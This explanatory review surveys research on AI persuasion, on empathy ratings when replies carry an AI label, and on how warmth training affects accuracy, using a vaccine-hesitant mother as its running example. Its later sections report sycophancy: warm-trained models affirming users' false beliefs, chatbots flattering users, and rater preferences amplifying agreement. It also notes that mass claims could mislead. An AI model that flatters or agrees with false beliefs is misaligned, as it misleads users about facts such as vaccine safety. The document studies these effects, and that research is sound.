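Human persuaders could choose their own approach, and in 71 percent of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. Because the approaches weren't randomly assigned, persuaders may have turned to stories and questions when someone was resisting. Still, the result doesn't suggest that skilled people have a gentler method that works better in text.

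The number of claims also predicted which groups of persuaders, human or AI, did best, and it was a better predictor than the number of *accurate* claims. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). Someone who wanted to mislead the mother could therefore use the same method, with a long list of claims about vaccine injuries.

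Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment found no evidence that people hold on to a change of mind longer when another person has listened to them.

Changes in policy opinions also seem to fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs, which had not significantly rebounded after two months. In the 2025 experiments, only 36 to 42 percent of the effect on political opinions remained after one month. One untested explanation is that people keep hearing opposing arguments about policy but rarely hear new defences of a conspiracy theory they gave up.

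### When the goal is action

People who change their opinion don't necessarily act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

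In the first experiment, instructing the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. But both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information instruction was again among the best at changing attitudes but the weakest of eight at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for combining all the strategies.

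Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far an approach changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. But they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. They argue this is because changing minds and getting people to act are separate tasks. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

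By this reasoning, a parent who accepts that MMR is safe but keeps putting off the appointment needs help choosing a day more than they need another study. The mother who thinks the vaccine causes autism needs the evidence first. The split between willingness and appointments among the Romanian doctors' patients fits this.

Information can still lead people to act when it concerns the action itself. In the last of the experiments against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what a donation to Save the Children achieves. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, so the facts may not account for the whole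 effect. None of the eight strategies in the petition experiment involved listening or building rapport, so it did not test whether warmth would get people to act.

### Why stories work on prejudice

The experiments on prejudice seem to show the opposite. In deep canvassing about undocumented immigrants, whether by an AI or by people, attitudes changed when the conversations included stories, but not when they offered only information or arguments.

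Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Santoro and colleagues compared conversations that had a story with conversations that didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues compared storytelling with an AI that was already arguing as well as it could. Compared with the control group in Hackenburg's study, the storytelling instruction moved opinions by about 8 points and deep canvassing by about 7, though facts moved them more.

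The kind of belief probably explains some of the remaining difference. Evidence can show that MMR doesn't cause autism. Coldness toward immigrants isn't a factual claim, so no study can refute it, but an account of one immigrant's life may give a voter a perspective they lacked. Policy views fall in between. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the experiments also differed in who did the persuading, how long they had and whether they spoke or wrote. A canvasser on a doorstep can state only a few facts in ten minutes, and an AI that gave 20 accurate ones about immigrants might reduce prejudice too.

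Some results involve both beliefs and feelings. The stories that Santoro and colleagues tested changed both prejudice and views on a policy. In the experiments where chatbots played supporters of the other party, people whose beliefs about their opponents became more accurate also felt warmer toward them. What a persuader says seems to matter for feelings as well as for factual beliefs, and which material is useful seems to depend on what the person is missing.

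There is better evidence that the choice of outcome matters, because some experiments measured two outcomes after the same conversation. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot had no advantage in changing views on the issue, but it did improve feelings toward opponents and willingness to talk again. Costello and colleagues measured how far people still believed the theory, not how they felt about those who reject it. If rapport mainly improves feelings and keeps people talking, their experiments would not have measured most of its value.

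Poor listening by the AI is the weakest explanation for why listening didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listening and storytelling may work less well when people see an AI as less empathic than a person. But good listening didn't make even professional canvassers more persuasive, so listening equally well probably wouldn't help an AI either.

The mother already has a vivid story, her nephew's. An account of a child who caught measles could make that disease feel as real to her as autism does, and so affect her decision. But it wouldn't help her judge whether the vaccine causes autism. For that, she needs to hear how often autism occurs in unvaccinated children.

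### The combination nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested all four combinations of rapport and facts: both, facts alone, rapport alone, and neither. The first conspiracy experiment comes closest, with three.

| | Usual rapport | Little rapport |
|---|---|---|
| **With facts** | Belief fell 10.9 points | Belief fell 11.6 points |
| **Without facts** | Belief fell 3.8 points | Not tested |

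The empty cell matters because rapport could work differently with and without facts. If a cold conversation without facts lowered belief by only 1.4 points, rapport would add 2.4 points to the drop when the AI offers no facts and nothing when it does. If that conversation lowered belief by 3.8 points, rapport would have no effect in either case. Even the top row doesn't isolate the effect of rapport, because the AI with little rapport also had instructions not to persuade.

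In a better experiment, researchers would choose the facts in advance and use the same ones in warm and cold replies, as in the two versions of the MMR rebuttal. They would ask participants whether they felt understood, and they would recruit many more of them. Detecting a difference of 2 points instead of 6 takes about nine times as many people, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Since an AI can't correct someone who has stopped talking to it, the researchers could also let people leave whenever they liked and invite them back a week later.

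## How people judge empathy they know comes from an AI

The conspiracy experiments suggest that an AI needs little rapport to change a factual belief, but rapport may still affect how people feel about a conversation and whether they return to it. Most research on rapport is about conversations between people, where the listener can feel something. A chatbot provides expressed empathy, meaning words that show understanding of someone's feelings and concern for them, whether or not the speaker feels anything. People usually rate these words as less empathic when they know a program wrote them, but knowing this seems to have much less effect on whether the program persuades them.

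### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for several different things. Mark Davis, an emeritus professor at Eckerd College, complains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that nobody agrees on a definition. Experiments on AI usually distinguish three kinds of empathy.

| Kind of empathy | What it involves | What a chatbot might write to the mother |
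|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Understanding what someone feels | "You're afraid your daughter will go through what your nephew did." |
| Affective | Sharing the feeling | "It breaks my heart too." |
| Motivational | Caring about the person and wanting to help | "I really want your daughter to be all right." |

The mother can check from the text alone whether the chatbot has understood her, because she knows what she is afraid of. If the description fits, the chatbot can address the right worry, whatever is going on inside it. No wording can prove that the writer is heartbroken, so she has to judge that from what she believes about the writer. Caring is partly visible, since a reply can offer real help. But help from a person is a sign of caring because that person could have done something else with the time, whereas a chatbot would have answered anyone.

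If readers think this way, an AI label should lower their ratings of sharing and caring more than their ratings of understanding.

### Replies from an unnamed author

AI replies get very high ratings for compassion when readers don't know who wrote them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale.

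In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers, and the 54 raters didn't know which replies were human. The AI's replies scored 4.08 on average and the human ones 3.50 (*d* = 0.73). In a later experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline, and raters who didn't know the source still scored the AI's replies 0.83 points higher. In the donation experiment described earlier, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers.

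The helpline comparison is limited evidence against the volunteers. They had trained to help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voice, but in this study they had to write a single reply. The raters were also bystanders, not the people with the problem.

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares the AI's performance to the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess the weight of a cow, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is more accurate than most of the guesses. A language model is trained on many people's attempts to console each other, so its replies may similarly avoid any one person's clumsiness. Thornton's explanation is plausible and doesn't require the AI to feel anything.

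### The same words with an AI label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of being told who wrote it. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant. The researchers told them that the reply came from an AI or from a person, regardless of who had written it. A total of 456 people rated how heard the reply made them feel on a seven-point scale.

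A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, gives the averages from the public data. AI-written replies scored 5.74, compared with 5.17 for human-written ones. Replies labelled as AI scored 5.13, compared with 5.81 for those labelled as human. The label mattered about equally for both kinds of text, so the two effects can be added. Compared with an honestly labelled human reply, an honestly labelled AI reply gains 0.57 points from its text and loses 0.68 from its label, so the two score about the same.

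*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on how labeling a reply as human or AI affects people's judgments of its empathy, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. In the basic design, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that another person had written it. People rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic, across replies of different lengths and from different models.

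The gap in ratings depended on the kind of empathy, which broadly fits the argument about what a text can show. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that emphasized understanding almost the same whether they were labeled human or AI. Replies that emphasized sharing or caring got higher ratings when labeled human. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies labeled human if they suspected that an AI had helped write them.

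*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first of these studies at Stanford with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a slightly larger gap. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis and colleagues, 2024) tested how labeling the source affects people's judgments of medical advice. Advice labeled as coming from a person working with an AI was rated no better than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

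Newer research suggests the penalty may be small in some settings. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate relationship advice from humans and from GPT-4 in two experiments. In both, participants rated the AI's texts higher for understanding and caring, but not for sharing the other person's feelings. The label had no statistically significant effect in the first experiment and a modest one in the second.

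| Study | People | What they judged | Drop under the AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 456 | A reply about their own situation | 0.49 for feeling heard |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | A reply about their own experience | 0.34 for empathy |
| Zhao | 272 | A reply about their own experience | 0.47 for empathy |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 | Medical advice | 0.27 for empathy, 0.28 for reliability |
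| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Relationship advice for someone else | 0.21 for sharing feelings, 0.26 for overall quality |

Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to friendly AI and stopped rating it lower, but their results don't establish this. Even in their first experiment, average ratings were lower under the AI label on every measure, and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if it passed a strict threshold. They also chose texts that sounded especially human. Participants judged advice meant for someone else, and people may care more about who wrote a reply when the problem is their own.

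People with a more favourable attitude to AI gave higher ratings in these experiments. Festor and colleagues didn't measure regular use, which could have a different effect. Regular users might discount a chatbot's sympathy less because they are used to it, or more because they have seen the same phrases repeatedly. Zhao's result from late 2025 gives no sign that the penalty is disappearing, although half of those participants were over 46.

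### Choosing a person anyway

People may prefer human empathy even when they rate AI empathy more highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose a source and then gave them a reply that really came from it. In three of the four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI".

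Participants chose to receive a reply from a human rather than an AI 57 to 62 percent of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard. The ratings gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points when the replies came from crisis responders and other writers selected for their empathy.

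In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human rather than the AI to reply to 58 percent of them. Hours later, they read replies to one situation they had assigned to a human and one they had assigned to the AI. The AI's replies again scored slightly higher, by about a quarter of a point. However, people may have chosen a human for their most painful situations, which are harder to respond to well, so this comparison is less reliable than one with random assignment.

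A 58 percent share is a mild preference, and about a quarter of participants in this study chose the AI most of the time. In other experiments, people were willing to accept some inconvenience for a human's attention. Rubin and colleagues let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one, and many chose to wait. Some waited just for a person to read what they had written, without replying. Nautilus reports that 40 percent of people in one experiment were willing to wait up to two years. That answer probably reflects how much people value a human reader more than what they would do with an urgent problem.

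### Does empathy have to cost something?

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of Rubin's co-authors, thinks the discount makes sense. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, treats empathy as a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is expensive to send. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Empathizing takes time, attention and feeling, and nobody has an unlimited supply of them.
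2. A person who spends them on you shows that you matter to them, which makes it more likely that they will help you in future.
3. A chatbot's reply costs it nothing, and it would do the same for anyone.
4. The same words therefore tell you less when they come from a chatbot.

This would explain why even a suspicion of AI help lowers people's ratings. A friend's message is weaker evidence of friendship if it might have taken five seconds to write. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry says that empathy loses this function when it becomes "cheap, automated, or outsourced".

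According to Festor and colleagues, the philosophers Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that AI can't have emotional empathy even in principle, because it can't experience the other person's emotions. On this view, making a chatbot's replies slower or more expensive wouldn't change that.

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, replies that what matters is how expressions of empathy make people feel. It adds that AI can simulate empathy without some of the biases that make people sympathize more readily with some than with others. A chatbot also doesn't get tired. Someone awake and frightened at 2 a.m., with no friend to call, may get real comfort from a patient reply.

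Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different benefits. Comfort can help someone in the moment without showing them who will be there later. The two sides also largely agree on the evidence. Perry and Inzlicht co-wrote a review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), which concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic but rate it lower when they think an AI wrote it.

The argument that AI empathy means less because it takes no effort is weaker as an account of what people think when they give these ratings. In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants knew which replies came from the AI but still judged that it had put in more effort than the humans. Participants also felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, so they do care about effort, but they don't appear to assume that the AI made none. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants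 may have answered as if the AI were a person. Participants may also have just been rating how much work the text seemed to have taken.

The expectation of future help can't fully explain why people value empathy less when they think it comes from an AI, either. In the basic experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the supposed human was an anonymous stranger who was unlikely to help the participant again. Perry could answer that people bring habits from their friendships to conversations with strangers, which is reasonable but hard to test.

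A chatbot that has to disagree with someone loses little by showing that it understands them, because readers value understanding almost as much when they know it comes from an AI. It has more to lose by claiming to be heartbroken. The section on manipulation discusses whether such a claim is also deceptive. The mother needs the chatbot, without committing itself to her for life, to grasp that her fear comes from what happened to her nephew.

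### What the discount does to a correction

An AI label can lower trust as well as perceived empathy. Reis and colleagues found that people judged medical advice less reliable when they thought an AI had written it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) describes a similar result from Karinshak and colleagues, who compared AI-written messages in favour of vaccination with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. People rated the AI's messages more highly when they didn't know the source, but preferred the agency's when they did.

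Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI label also makes a correction less persuasive. They recruited 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject, and each person discussed their belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a more conversational, human-sounding tone.

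Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims fell by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference.

The test of the label was weaker than it seems, because only 45 percent of the "expert" group described the speaker as human when the researchers asked later, and 21 percent mentioned that it might have been an AI. If believing the speaker was human added 4 points to the drop, and 45 percent of the expert group but nobody in the AI group believed it, the groups would differ by only 1.8 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Participants who thought they were talking to a person showed a similar drop, but they weren't a random sample of the participants.

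*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) reports an experiment in which a much larger share of people believed the labels. About 95 percent of people who saw an AI label believed it, as did 89 percent of those who saw a human label. An AI wrote all the messages, which moved opinions on policies by an average of 9.7 points. They were 1 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference could be due to chance. The plausible range is from about 3 points less persuasive to 1 point more. The experiment tested only single messages about policy, but together with Boissin's result, it makes a large penalty for the AI label unlikely.

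People may still respond slightly less well to a message they know comes from an AI, particularly on health. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". A chatbot's correction of a belief about MMR can still work, but the finding suggests that the mother might be slightly easier to persuade if she thought a person had written it.

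People's beliefs about a chatbot's motives may matter more than whether it is a machine. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that models persuade people less when people see them as politically biased. The stronger of two treatments in the experiment also made people less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20). By the same reasoning, a mother who suspects drug companies influence the chatbot's answers could resist it more than one who only knows it has no feelings.

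Ratings of empathy can fall without a matching fall in persuasion, which isn't very surprising. Whether a reply shows care depends on its author, but the finding that autism is about equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated children doesn't depend on who mentions it. To accept the finding, the mother has to trust that the chatbot is reporting it accurately, but she doesn't have to believe that the chatbot is sad for her. If its sympathy strikes her as hollow, she might accept the evidence and still take her next worry to a friend.

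### Feeling less judged by a machine

Talking to an AI might also have an advantage, because a person who hears the mother's reasons might think her foolish or selfish, and might tell others. Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* quotes this kind of explanation for the 2024 conspiracy result from Annie Duke, a writer on decision-making and former poker champion. She suspected that talking to a machine "didn't trigger identity in the same way", so participants could be more open-minded.

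Some evidence suggests that people find machines easier to talk to. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more personal information to chatbots, perhaps because they feared criticism less. In the experiments with chatbots that spoke for the other political party, people found the prospect of a political discussion less unpleasant with an AI than with a human opponent.

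But easier disclosure doesn't necessarily make a conversation more useful. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

Fear of judgment also doesn't seem to explain why AI corrects beliefs so well. Boissin and colleagues found that people who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds about conspiracy theories no more than those who thought they were talking to an expert. If people gave up these beliefs because a machine didn't make them defensive, the first group should have changed their minds more. In their written responses, people who thought they were talking to an AI used slightly simpler and less varied language, but the logic of their arguments was much the same.

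The AI label in that experiment might have made people both less defensive and less trusting, and the two effects could have cancelled out, leaving no net change in belief. The setting may also have hidden an advantage of the AI label, because participants in an anonymous online survey had little to fear from the opinion of a supposed expert they didn't know. The mother has more reason to worry about what her daughter's doctor or her nephew's parents think of her.

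If people do admit more to a machine, that would probably help in a disagreement because an AI persuades best when it can answer a person's actual reasons. Perhaps the mother had encouraged her nephew's parents to get him vaccinated and has blamed herself for his autism ever since. She might keep that from a doctor and talk about side effects instead, and the doctor would then answer the wrong worry. If she told a chatbot, it could explain that the vaccine didn't cause his autism, so she wasn't to blame.

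## What a warm manner does to an AI's accuracy and persuasiveness

Suppose the mother tells a chatbot that she once urged her nephew's parents to vaccinate him, and that she has blamed herself for his autism ever since. The chatbot has to respond to her guilt and correct her false belief that the vaccine caused his autism. A kind reply can do both, but people often bend the truth to be kind, and language models learn from what people write. A model that learns to sound kind may therefore also correct people less.

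Studies of "warm" AI vary at least three different things, which can come apart:

| What the study varies | What the chatbot might write to the mother |
|---|---|
| Surface style, such as greetings, praise and emojis | "Hi there! What a great question!" |
| Expressed empathy | "You've been carrying this guilt for a long time." |
| Agreement | "You may well be right that the vaccine caused it." |

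Only the last of these replies is inaccurate. The worry is that teaching a model to be friendly and empathetic also makes it agree more.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then gave the five finished models further training, called fine-tuning, on the rewritten replies.

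An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and words such as "we", and to avoid emojis and most greetings. The study therefore varied expressed empathy more than surface style. It also tested strong warmth, since GPT-4o had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so GPT-4o may have softened some facts without their noticing.

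The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the subject. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by an average of 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worst combinations of model and question.

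The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
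| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page for the paper (2026) describes a warm model that was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but the warm one began by calling coughing "an interesting response". The mother's message would contain both sadness and a false belief, the combination on which warm training did the most harm.

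Several checks suggest that the models hadn't just become less capable. All but the smallest did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In their most informative check, cold training, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations, this time rewritten to be concise and unemotional. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models' rates, so further training on these conversations didn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

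The researchers also told three models to be warm instead of training them to be. The harm was smaller and less consistent than with training, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

### Does the fault lie with warmth or with the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). A model that trains further on one kind of text can get worse at tasks that look different, a problem known as distribution shift, and casual conversations with ChatGPT don't look much like exam questions. To separate this effect from that of warmth, the researchers also trained a group of models on the same conversations with the original replies.

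They used 15,870 conversations and three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The table averages the three models' results on the subjects that both papers tested in a similar way.

| Test | Correct before training | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
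| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models lost accuracy in both cases, and the warm replies lowered it no more than the original replies did. Warmth may therefore not explain any of the errors small models make on ordinary questions.

This narrows the first result but doesn't overturn it. Cold training did little harm in the earlier study, which is hard to explain if any training on such conversations makes models worse. Model size could reconcile the findings, since the cold-trained models were much larger than those in the reply, and small models may lose accuracy from almost any further training. But the cold replies were also more concise than the originals, which may have helped on the tests and hidden some of the damage.

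The two papers also used different question formats. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while the earlier study let models answer in their own words. A model that must choose between two answers can't give a vague one to the question about coughing and heart attacks.

The reply is weakest as evidence about sycophancy because its three models already sided with the user on about 94 to 96 percent of the sycophancy questions before any training, which left little room for an increase. The researchers also added emotion to the questions for two of the models, Llama and DeepSeek. This made both slightly less sycophantic, the opposite of what the first study would suggest, but they still sided with the user at least 86 percent of the time.

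Some of the reply's own results also count against uniform warmth. The researchers trained models to match their tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for users pushing a view and warm ones for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models were more honest after this training than after training on warm replies alone. In a preliminary experiment with one further model, directly rewarding empathy weakened both honesty and factual recall.

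The finding that warm models affirm more false beliefs therefore still holds, especially for larger models and sad users. But neither team trained a leading 2026 model, so the size of the problem in current chatbots is uncertain.

### Whether warmth persuades

A warm manner might still be worth some risk to accuracy if it made true corrections more convincing. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested how surface style affected 407 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

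The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. In the warm version, it opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. In the tailored version, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. It did both with some people and neither with others.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less effective, on a 100-point scale, at lowering confidence in the experts. Adding both made it only 3.6 points less effective, a difference that could be due to chance.

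The version of the assistant had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Among those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after talking to the assistant.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. But warmth and tailoring also changed the length and readability of the replies, and warmth alone no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for this.

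The scenario also didn't test the main way warmth is supposed to help, which is by making people less defensive about beliefs they already hold. Nobody had an existing opinion about an imaginary flood barrier. The assistant's praise was also unrelated to the person's feelings. The experiment is therefore modest evidence against praise and emojis, but it provides little evidence on whether empathy would help a frightened parent accept a correction.

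In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The experiment varied whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. None of these differences clearly changed how much of a virtual €10 people gave.

People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet gave them slightly more, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. A manner that people like therefore may not get them to act. But the experiment did not vary empathy toward the user, and nobody gave away real money.

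### Sycophancy in spoken conversations

Most of these experiments used text, but a voice might make friendliness more influential. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom spent about ten minutes discussing aloud with GPT-4o whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model either defended one of these positions or had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

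Compared with the control group, people moved toward the model's assigned position by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it argued the opposite. The model offered evidence in 98 percent of the first group's conversations and 88 percent of the second's.

Another AI then labelled a conversation sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's view and avoided any real challenge, or softened its disagreement until little was left. By this definition, which combines agreement with style, between 87 and 98 percent of conversations were sycophantic, depending on the model's assigned position.

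Sycophancy had no detectable link to how much people's opinions changed, but it was associated with feeling better about the conversation, feeling more aligned with the AI and finding it more persuasive. People's sense of being persuaded was therefore a poor guide to whether they had changed their minds.

The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, and only about one conversation in ten was free of it. The estimate is therefore imprecise, and the study could have missed an effect of nearly half a point in either direction. In the experiments with advisers who sometimes argued for wrong answers, though, flattery was associated with success. Overall, this evidence gives a chatbot little reason to flatter someone it wants to correct, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

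### Why people reward the chatbot that corrects them less

Flattery has a clearer effect on what people think of a chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version judged claims on their merits and stayed respectful, an ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

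The researchers first tested how well each version resisted a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. Without that pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

Two hundred Americans then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.7 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.5. They also found the objective version less satisfying than the ordinary one (3.8 against 4.4) and trusted it less (3.7 against 4.3). The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable.

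The policies participants discussed had no correct answer, so participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the tone in which the objective version disagreed. A warmer version that disagreed just as often might have scored better.

Other experiments point the same way but suggest that people don't want agreement at any price:

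- In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. About 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.
- *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people thought a sycophantic model was both more capable and more moral.
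- In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot that opposed their view less (4.6) than one that reinforced it (5.2). But a balanced chatbot scored highest (5.5).
- *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people found chatbots slightly less likable when they behaved like companions, particularly when they made claims about their relationship with the user. Invalidating the user also made them less likable.

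People can notice sycophancy, at least when it is blatant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily distinguished chatbots that researchers had made more sycophantic from ones made less sycophantic (*d* = 2.32).

Developers use these preferences to train chatbots. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new replies. Training then pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring replies.

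Training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose that in 55 of every 100 comparisons, raters prefer the reply that tells the mother she may be right. The scoring model will learn to score such replies slightly higher, and the chatbot may then learn to give them most of the time.

The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that replies matching a user's view often get higher ratings, and that training on those ratings can make models less truthful. In one example recounted by Frantzi and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become "noticeably more sycophantic".

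### Warm in tone and firm on the facts

A model could in principle learn to be warm without agreeing if its training examples separated the two. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either would work.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on disagreeable users who received warm, calming replies, so that the models would see examples of kindness without giving in. Their goal was to keep warm models from producing harmful content, not to keep them accurate. Matching tone to the task, as in the reply to the Oxford study, raised the share of questions on which one small model resisted users' views from 4 percent to only about 10 percent.

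Instructions have worked better so far. In *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues had an AI play users who pressured eight recent models over ten-turn conversations. Another AI gave each conversation separate scores for sycophancy and for how well the model responded to the user's feelings, so a reply could acknowledge the mother's guilt without being counted as agreeing with her about the vaccine.

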